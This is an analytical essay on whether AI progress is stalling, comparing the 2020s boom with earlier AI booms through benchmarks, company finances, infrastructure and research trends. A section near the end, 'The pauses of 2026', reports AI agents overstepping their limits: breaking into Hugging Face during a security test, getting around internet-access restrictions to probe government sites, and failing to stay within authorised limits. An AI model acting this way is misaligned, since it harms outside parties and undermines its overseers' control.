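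The calculation also depends on recognising a correct solution, which is easier for a proof or a program than for a business plan. This is consistent with Bengio and colleagues' finding that computation at answer time had helped most with complex reasoning in mathematics, software engineering and science. Noam Brown, who worked on o1, made a much-quoted comparison from poker, in which 20 seconds of thinking about a hand matched a 100,000-fold increase in a model's size and training time. This does not show that other tasks would benefit as much.

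Bengio and colleagues report that more computation in pre-training still improves models, although a growing share of the gains comes from later stages of training. So Sutskever's claim was probably right about shrinking returns, but too strong if "plateaued" meant that the gains had ended.

### A new paradigm or more scaling?

People who see reasoning models as a continuation of scaling point out that developers built them on the same pre-trained networks and improved them by adding computation. Brown called the approach a "new dimension for scaling", according to The Decoder, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang spoke of a "second scaling law". Huang has a commercial interest in this view because Nvidia sells the chips, but his description fits. In this view, when adding computation at one stage stops improving results, developers add it at another, much as chipmakers turned to parallel processors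 when clock speeds stalled.

Others emphasise what changed. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting what a person wrote, whereas reinforcement learning can reward a correct answer that no person has written. Sutskever said that the field was back in an "age of wonder and discovery". Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten, lists computation at answer time among the half-dozen landmark discoveries behind today's models, alongside neural networks. The AI researcher François Chollet went further, arguing in 2024 that language models could not solve mathematics problems alone and needed a separate search through possible solutions. In his view, deep learning should therefore not get the credit for such progress.

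Newport compared pre-training to building a car and the later stages of training to souping it up, and he expected those later stages to bring only incremental improvements. The scores since August 2025 count against that forecast, at least on tasks with checkable answers.

If a paradigm includes a field's model problems and standards as well as its methods, reasoning models changed part of one. Researchers kept the network and the pre-training but adopted new training problems and a new definition of success. If this counts as a new paradigm, it was on sale before most people had heard of the plateau, so the 26 years from back-propagation to AlexNet are a poor guide to how long a successor takes to arrive. The change could also be called scaling, in which case a stall in one kind of scaling was weak evidence about the others.

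### What the sceptics still have right

Benchmark scores are least reliable near the top of the range, where disagreement is greatest. SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real software problems, was one of Obsolete's main pieces of evidence, because GPT-4 Turbo had solved 2.8 percent of it and GPT-5 solved 65 percent. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which inflates their scores. It had also audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent of them, or about 82 of the test's 500 problems, had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. A perfect programmer could therefore score as low as 84 percent. The rise from 2.8 to 65 percent is too large to dismiss because of these flaws, but a difference of a few points near the top means little.

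High benchmark scores may also fail to translate into useful work. Obsolete rejected the claim that AI had hit a wall, but it cited METR experiments in which AI tools slowed programmers down while the programmers thought they were being helped, and in which code that passed automated tests still needed much more work. The writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), reads OpenAI's results on its own real research tasks as flat while benchmark scores were rising. That is one person's reading of one company's tasks, and very hard tasks can hide partial improvement. Still, this kind of evidence would matter most if benchmark scores had stopped reflecting practical ability.

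A weaker form of Marcus's complaint about reliability still holds. METR's main figure is for tasks that a model fails half the time, a failure rate few employers would accept. According to Bengio and colleagues, by early 2026 AI agents could *reliably* complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The horizon at a 50% success rate had by then reached several hours. Bengio and colleagues also found that leading systems still made mistakes on simple tasks such as counting the objects in a picture. Reliability is therefore well behind peak performance, but it has been improving, whereas Marcus described a lack of progress in 2022.

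### What each view would have predicted in late 2024

| View | Forecast it suggested | Outcome by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Booms end in busts | Disappointing models drive sponsors away | Confidence dipped in 2025, without a general collapse in funding |
| New methods end plateaus | Pre-training stalls until another method takes over | Right if reasoning models count as another method |
| Past cases are a poor guide | Measured trends continue | Right about direction, too low on pace |

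The bust view came closest to being right in the autumn of 2025. *We're not in an 'AI winter'* (Goldman, 2025) described a "cold snap" among customers and investors, and *Is there an AI Winter coming?* (Cambridge Judge Business School, 2025) attributed the change of mood partly to GPT-5. But spending kept growing. Lovely had expected investment to collapse if deep learning really hit a wall, but the period didn't test this because deep learning did not hit one. The period does count against the idea that loud disappointment alone is enough to make investment collapse.

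The view that new methods end plateaus was the best explanation available in November 2024, and o1 was an obvious candidate for the new method. But this view gave no reason to expect the change of method to take months instead of decades, and no way to choose between o1 and the more radical replacements that LeCun and others preferred. A follower of LeCun would have expected language models to level off, and would have been wrong about the next two years, whatever happens later.

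Extending past trends would have given specific forecasts, but they would have been too low. The best score on the Capabilities Index rose by about 17 points in the 21 months from GPT-4 in March 2023 to o1 in December 2024. The same rise over the next 21 months would have brought it to about 160 in September 2026, compared with the actual 167. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a time horizon of 60 minutes. At METR's long-run doubling time of seven months, that would have grown to a little over three hours a year later, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. Nobody could have made these exact forecasts in 2024, because neither measure was public yet, but they show that even someone who expected steady progress would probably have underestimated it. Lovely would not bet against further improvement, but he aimed too low by expecting it to be slower than in the years since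 AlexNet.

Forecasts based on trends also depend on where the forecaster starts counting. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander argues against predicting a plateau merely because growth curves eventually flatten. For processes nobody understands, he recommends Lindy's law, the rule that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. In late 2024, the rule gave another twelve years of progress counting from AlexNet, but only four counting from GPT-3. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Nicholas Carlini advised everyone in 2025 to keep "wide margins of error" about how far language models would go, advice that has held up better than most of the point forecasts.

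### What a real plateau would look like

At Epoch AI's recent estimate of 14 points a year, the Capabilities Index should rise 21 points in 18 months. A rise of less than 5 points in that time would be hard to explain by the timing of releases. No period since GPT-4 has been nearly that slow. Even in the eight months before GPT-5, the index rose about 7 points.

The tests behind the index would also need to be hard enough that scores could keep rising, unlike MMLU-Pro, on which Shukla treated 90 percent as a stand-in for general intelligence. New tasks that take people days or weeks would be more informative, especially if developers could not train on them and METR or a similar group reported the length of tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time as well as 50 percent.

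The plateau would also have to persist despite extra effort. If several developers each spent much more on pre-training, reinforcement learning and computation at answer time, and none of the three brought clear gains, they would have no obvious place left to move their spending. If only one of the three stalled, the situation would resemble that of November 2024.

Outsiders might not find out quickly whether AI progress has stalled. When Bloomberg reported on Claude 3.5 Opus, Anthropic had trained the model but was holding it back. Released models can therefore stop improving while unreleased ones get better, but a company can also hide a failed training run by not releasing the result. To tell these cases apart, an independent evaluator would have to test the unreleased models and know how much computation was used to train them.

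## How far today's conditions match those of earlier booms

The expert system XCON kept working through the bust that ended the 1980s boom in such systems, so rising test scores do not show that today's AI companies are safe from a similar bust. Whether one could happen depends on who pays for AI, what buyers get for their money, and what other methods researchers could turn to if the current one stalled.

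Haigh's table of 20th- and 21st-century AI in Communications of the ACM, drawn up in about 2024, covers some of these conditions. The last column below shows how each row compares with 2026.

| 20th-century AI | 21st-century AI | Does the second column still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Huge hype | Spectacular hype | Yes |
| Needs the fastest computers | The same | Yes |
| The name covers an arbitrary collection of technologies | The same | Less than before, since most people now mean language models |
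| Loose connection to human thought | The same | Yes |
| Mostly academic | Mostly commercial | Yes |
| Government money | Investors' money | Partly, since customers now pay much of the cost |
| Symbols | Neural networks | Yes |
| Search guided by rules of thumb | Statistical prediction | Partly, since reasoning models may also try several solutions |
| People write the rules | The system trains itself on masses of data | Mostly, though experts supply some of the data |
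| Explicit knowledge | Knowledge spread over connection weights | Yes |
| Little use outside the laboratory | Wide use on large technology platforms | Yes, and in many other companies |
| Critics call it empty hype | Critics call it all-powerful, biased and controlled by oligarchs | Critics now say both |

The condition in the last row has changed most visibly. *Is the AI boom a bubble waiting to pop?* (Ren and Reinicke, 2026) reports that more than 12,000 news stories mentioned an "AI bubble" in November 2025, about as many as in the previous ten months combined. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that advocacy groups are suing Anthropic and other developers for knowingly building models that could cause catastrophic harm.

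Half of the rows describe the technology, but upkeep costs and the small number of sponsors contributed more to the bust of the 1980s. The rows on money and use are therefore the most relevant.

### Who pays

Investors were still willing to put money into AI in late 2026, though they were nervous. Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November and raised $81.3 billion, a record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index had fallen more than 11 percent since early October, amid worries about a bubble. Anthropic's shares still ended their first day 17 percent above the offer price.

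Haigh wrote that faith in general intelligence, not proven savings or productivity, was driving the investment. Customers have since started to pay far more. The annual and half-year figures for Anthropic below come from its share prospectus, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026). The quarterly figures come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). American rules require an audit of the annual accounts in a prospectus but not of figures for part of a year.

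| Company and period | Revenue | Operating loss | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | $0.4 billion | $3.0 billion | Annual accounts |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | $8.1 billion | Annual accounts |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $0.7 billion | Company, part-year |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | About $17 billion | $0.6 billion | Company, part-year |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $10.9 billion | Unnamed sources |

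The two companies count revenue differently, so the table doesn't reliably show which is larger, but it does show that they depend on investors to very different degrees. Anthropic's customers nearly cover its operating costs. Its revenue per dollar spent on computing rose from less than 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025 to about two dollars in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Anthropic's widely reported 80-billion-dollar loss is mostly an accounting charge that arose because the company had become more valuable. If OpenAI's figures are right, it still spends more than twice what it takes in.

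Reports of OpenAI's growth are inconsistent. At the end of September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited unnamed sources who put its annual recurring revenue near 70 billion dollars. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) gives a rate of about 50 billion, unchanged since September. The lower figure fits the quarterly total better. A rate of 70 billion a year means 5.8 billion in September, which would leave about 2.1 billion each for July and August, less than in an average month of the previous quarter. Mills's sources may have defined recurring revenue differently.

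On the lower figure, OpenAI's revenue did not grow for two months, and its quarterly result was nearly 20 percent below its own projections. Anthropic's growth also slowed, from more than 140 percent in the second quarter to about 47 percent in the third. But a company growing 47 percent every quarter would still be almost five times as large after a year, so that rate is slow only compared with early 2026.

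The number of paying customers matters as much as the amount they pay. OpenAI told investors that about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT. Anthropic depends more on companies. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss* (2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least 100,000 dollars over twelve months. By Tully's account, there were 950 such customers a year earlier. Anthropic still warned investors that it relied heavily on a relatively small number of customers and sales channels. Expert-systems startups had the same weakness, though Anthropic's position is far safer than theirs.

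### What the buyers get

Spending on equipment has grown faster than analysts expected. In January, analysts expected Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta to spend roughly 440 billion dollars over the next year, according to Ren and Reinicke. After the first-quarter results, the four companies planned to spend about 725 billion dollars in 2026, 77 percent more than in 2025, as Tom's Hardware (2026) reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*.

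Use is spreading more slowly. On the same Census Bureau question, the share of American firms that reported using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that 40 percent of companies with revenue above a billion dollars were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier, but the share of companies reporting any effect on their operating profit stayed at 37 percent.

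This is the strongest similarity to the 1980s, when many companies bought expert systems and few matched DEC's savings. However, a yes-or-no question about profit can't show whether the effect is growing at companies that already have one. Some companies may also have adopted agents too recently to see results in their accounts.

Renewals would be more informative. A manager can buy a system out of curiosity or fear of falling behind, but someone has to justify paying for a second year. Anthropic's count of large customers shows only the net change, so many companies could have tried the product and left. If the customers of 2025 were spending less while new ones arrived, total revenue would keep rising for a while, then drop quickly once new customers ran out. If older customers were spending more each year, the comparison with expert systems would be much weaker.

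### What a crash would stop

Railways and the dot-com boom suggest that investors can lose heavily on a technology that goes on to succeed. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) distinguishes financial bubbles, in which share prices rise far above what the companies are worth, from bubbles in the real economy, in which companies build far more than anyone needs yet. The two usually occur together.

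American railway companies borrowed heavily to lay new lines. When they had more bonds to sell than investors wanted, many went bankrupt and brought down one of New York's largest banks, and the panic of 1873 followed. The track remained, and Haigh recalls that the banker J.P. Morgan made his fortune by buying struggling railways cheaply in the 1880s. By 1900, railways made up 63 percent of the value of the American stock market, compared with 37 percent for technology companies at the end of 2024.

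In March 2000 Cisco, which made internet equipment, briefly became the most valuable company in the world. Its sales and profits are higher now than they were then, but it is no longer among the fifty most valuable companies. Haigh concludes that investors in the most fashionable technologies are always disappointed, but his own example of Oracle and the relational database is an exception.

Today's large technology companies look financially stronger than their predecessors on some measures. Ren and Reinicke report that Cisco's shares once traded at more than 200 times yearly earnings, while Nvidia's traded at less than 50 times in January 2026. The large AI companies also have less debt relative to earnings than the telecoms company WorldCom did. But borrowing is growing. Oracle sold $18 billion of bonds in September 2025, and its shares had fallen 37 percent by January.

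A crash would slow the growth of computing in stages:

1. Share prices fall, and companies can raise less money by selling shares or bonds.
2. AI developers and cloud companies cancel whatever orders their contracts allow.
3. Chipmakers sell less, and unfinished data centres wait for equipment.
4. The largest training runs stop growing at the old rate, though existing chips keep running.

Genewein and colleagues give yearly growth rates of 1.5-fold for hardware and 2.5-fold for spending, which roughly indicate the size of the effect. The table combines the same hardware improvement with different spending paths.

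| Yearly spending on the largest runs | Computation after three years |
|---|---|
| Keeps growing 2.5-fold a year | 53 times today's |
| Stays level | 3.4 times |
| Falls by half and stays there | 1.7 times |
| Falls by four-fifths and stays there | 0.7 times |

Even if spending halved, researchers would have more computation in three years than they have now. But they would have only about a thirtieth of the amount expected from the old trend, so a forecast based on that trend would be far too high. Hardware might also improve more slowly, because chipmakers pay for research out of sales, though bankrupt companies' chips would be sold cheaply, much as bankrupt railways were to Morgan.

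Chips would stay useful for less time than railway track. If computation per dollar improves 1.5-fold a year, a new chip does nearly eight times as much per dollar as one bought five years earlier. Graphics chips and related equipment make up around 80 percent of the cost of a data centre, according to Tully, so only the remaining fifth, which includes the buildings, would last as a railway embankment does.

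Anthropic resembles the railways more closely in what it owes. Tully reports seven contracts for computing capacity worth $630 billion, of which $441 billion (70 percent) cannot be cancelled. IBTimes UK puts the fixed or guaranteed payments up to June 2030 at $265.6 billion or more. Spread evenly over four years, that is about $66 billion a year, almost as much as Anthropic would take in over a year at its third-quarter pace and three times the annual rate at which it was spending on computing in the second quarter. But its reserves at the end of June and the proceeds of the share sale come to about $211 billion, enough for three years of these payments.

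Such contracts would delay the effect of a mild downturn, because the developer would keep receiving capacity and would have strong reason to use it. In a severe downturn they would make the effect worse, because a bankrupt developer stops paying for everything at once.

Research also needs less money than infrastructure, so it could continue if the companies chose to protect it. Governments would be a smaller source of support than they were in the 1980s. Koch and Peterson estimate that the American government spent more than 6 billion dollars on AI research in 2022, while Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least 20 billion.

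### Power and memory

Expert systems did not need new power stations, so we can learn little from the older booms about a shortage of electricity. In September 2026 the largest working AI data centre was xAI's Colossus 2, with a capacity of about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. If the computation in the largest data centre grew fourfold a year while chips did 40 percent more work per watt each year, its power needs would grow almost threefold a year. After three years one site would need about 22 gigawatts, as much as 22 large nuclear reactors produce. Developers can spread the work over several sites, but that would not reduce the total power needed.

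Memory is slow to supply data to the processor, and it could also limit growth if factories cannot make enough of it. New factories take years to build, so more money cannot relieve such a shortage quickly.

The price of renting an AI chip would help distinguish a slowdown caused by shortages from a bust. It would rise if developers wanted more computing than suppliers could provide, and fall if customers had lost interest. The price of using a model is less informative, since OpenAI's recent price cuts could reflect competition as much as weak demand. Shortages and a bust are also unlikely to happen together. If spending stopped growing and computation rose only 1.5-fold a year, the need for power would rise by just 7 percent a year, on the same assumption about efficiency.

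### Whether a successor is ready

A minority of researchers kept working on neural networks for decades before AlexNet. If language models stall, a new method would have to come from a similar minority, and some researchers fear that the field has become too uniform to support such a group.

In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They took the ten most distinctive words in each abstract as keywords and calculated how unequally each year's papers used them. Their measure, the Gini coefficient, is 0 if every keyword is equally common and close to 1 if a few dominate. It stayed near 0.26 until 2017, when Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. By 2025 it had risen to 0.33.

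A small example shows the size of that change. If four keywords have 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent of all uses, the coefficient is 0.25. If they have 5, 20, 30 and 45 percent, it is about 0.33. A shift of this size is noticeable, but the less popular subjects still appear.

Lu and colleagues also labelled each author as working in AI, computer systems or theory, according to where they published most in a given year. Of 918,862 changes of label, 54 percent were moves into AI. At most 46 percent were moves out of AI, so at least 70,000 more moves went into the field than out of it. This count covers all 36 years together, so it isn't evidence of a recent rush. AI's share of computer science papers suggests one more clearly, as it rose from 40 to over 55 percent between 2017 and 2025.

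Lu and colleagues treat each noun as an idea, which becomes established when it appears in at least ten papers in two consecutive years and dies after three years without that status. New ideas surged after AlexNet and again after the transformer, and then became scarcer. Each time, the number of living ideas followed an S-curve to a higher ceiling than before and then fell below it. The fall was slight after AlexNet and steep after the transformer. They found a similar cycle in structural biology. They infer that a stronger breakthrough uses up its ideas faster and leaves less for the next one to build on.

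This would weaken the case for expecting a new method to end the next plateau, but the evidence is thin. Nouns are a crude measure of ideas because researchers often give old words new meanings. "Attention" and "transformer" were both ordinary nouns before 2017. The fitted curve has up to six adjustable numbers, and there are only about six yearly counts between AlexNet and the transformer, so a good fit for that period is weak evidence. For the period since 2022, Lu and colleagues call the data "too thin for a definitive claim". They use the following year's papers to decide whether a noun is established, so with papers up to 2025 they can classify nouns only up to 2024.

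The categories are also too broad to show whether rivals to language models are disappearing. A researcher who moves from operating systems to AI adds to the concentration but has not abandoned a rival method. Answering the question would require counting the people working on each method within AI.

Koch and Peterson counted work on deep learning and on other machine-learning methods from 1993 to 2018. Work on deep learning rose sharply in 2013, while work on the other methods stayed roughly level. This suggests that the other methods kept most of their researchers even as their share of the growing field fell.

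Koch and Peterson also show how a narrow focus can produce progress. In 1987 DARPA held its first speech contest between two systems, a rule-based one from Carnegie Mellon and a statistical one from the company BBN. To everyone's surprise the statistical system won narrowly, and the next year it won decisively. Linguists had dismissed the statistical method as "dumb engineering", and years of argument had not changed their minds. Comparing the systems on a single score settled the dispute, and researchers then improved the winning method quickly because they agreed on what counted as better. Koch and Peterson find essentially no major innovation in network design from 2017 to 2021, a period in which language models improved greatly.

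Concentration has therefore been compatible with rapid progress as long as the shared method kept improving. It would become a handicap only when the method stopped improving, and Lu and colleagues' data do not come from such a period. Interviewed for Koch and Peterson's history, François Chollet said he expected researchers to develop new directions once the current approach had "run out of steam", though he noted that a few billion dollars more could always produce a little more progress.

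The same contests could let an outsider win again, but entering them has become expensive. AlexNet took less than a week to train on two graphics processors. GPT-4 reportedly cost more than 100 million dollars to train, according to Haigh, and developers expected the next generation to cost over a billion. A new method might be shown to work on a smaller task first, as deep networks were in speech. If its advantage appears only at full scale, its inventors will need a sponsor willing to risk a large sum on an alternative to the method that currently makes money.

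### AI systems in AI research

In earlier slumps, people did nearly all the research, so fewer grants meant fewer researchers. AI systems now do some of the work. Anthropic (2026) reported in *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code the company adopted in May 2026. In September it estimated that Claude was leading 26 percent of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic made these estimates using its own models, and nobody outside the company has confirmed them.

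An independent test had less favourable results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents questions from two unpublished research projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the projects' original authors rejected both results. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern" for tasks that take a skilled person a few days. People had to intervene in more than half of its successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

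Under Amdahl's law, the speedup from automating part of the research is limited by the part that remains. If AI did 26 percent of the research instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only 35 percent faster. The true gain could be larger, because AI also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because people have to check what it produces. If the share reached 90 percent, the same formula would allow a tenfold speedup.

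The older cases had no equivalent of AI systems that help with AI research, so they give no base rate for the effects. These systems could shorten a plateau by helping researchers find the next method. They could also tie research more closely to funding, because a company that had to give up computing capacity in a crash would lose some of its AI assistants along with its training runs.

### The pauses of 2026

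ALPAC's sponsors and the buyers of expert systems withdrew because the machines did less than they had hoped, whereas in 2026 developers paused some of their own work because the machines were doing things nobody had authorised. In July, OpenAI agents taking a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

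OpenAI stopped more work in September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* that the company would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

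Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. In the September essay that Moran quotes, he argued that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he promised on the day of the share sale to take as long as necessary to be confident that new systems are safe, and not to give in to business or political pressure.

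Fixed payments for computing make the promise harder to keep. Anthropic could use idle training capacity to serve customers, but only if enough customers wanted it. The pauses have not stopped all new products. PYMNTS reports that in October OpenAI introduced GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model for routine work such as processing invoices.

A forecaster could mistake a pause in releases for a plateau in capabilities, because published scores could flatten while developers held back stronger models. A long pause could also help cause a bust if investors had paid for growth that did not come. That bust would have a different cause from the one in the 1980s, and a forecaster could not infer from it that the technology had failed.

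### The conditions compared

The table compares each condition with the expert-systems boom. The last column shows which view the condition favours if it stays as it was in late 2026.

| Condition | Compared with the 1980s | View it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Hype | Similar | Booms end in busts, but only weakly |
| Sources of money | Different: investors and many paying customers | Past cases are a poor guide |
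| Reliance on a few large buyers | Similar at Anthropic, less so at OpenAI | Booms end in busts |
| Developers' fixed costs | Different: much larger, and closer to the railways | Booms end in busts |
| Benefit to buyers | Unknown: profit effects are flat and renewals unclear | None yet |
| Power and memory | Different, though how soon they will bind is unknown | Past cases are a poor guide |
| Survival of rival methods | Unknown | New methods end plateaus, if the rivals survive |
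| Cost of proving a new method | Different: probably much higher | Past cases are a poor guide |
| AI's part in AI research | Different | Past cases are a poor guide |
| Pauses out of caution | Different | Past cases are a poor guide |
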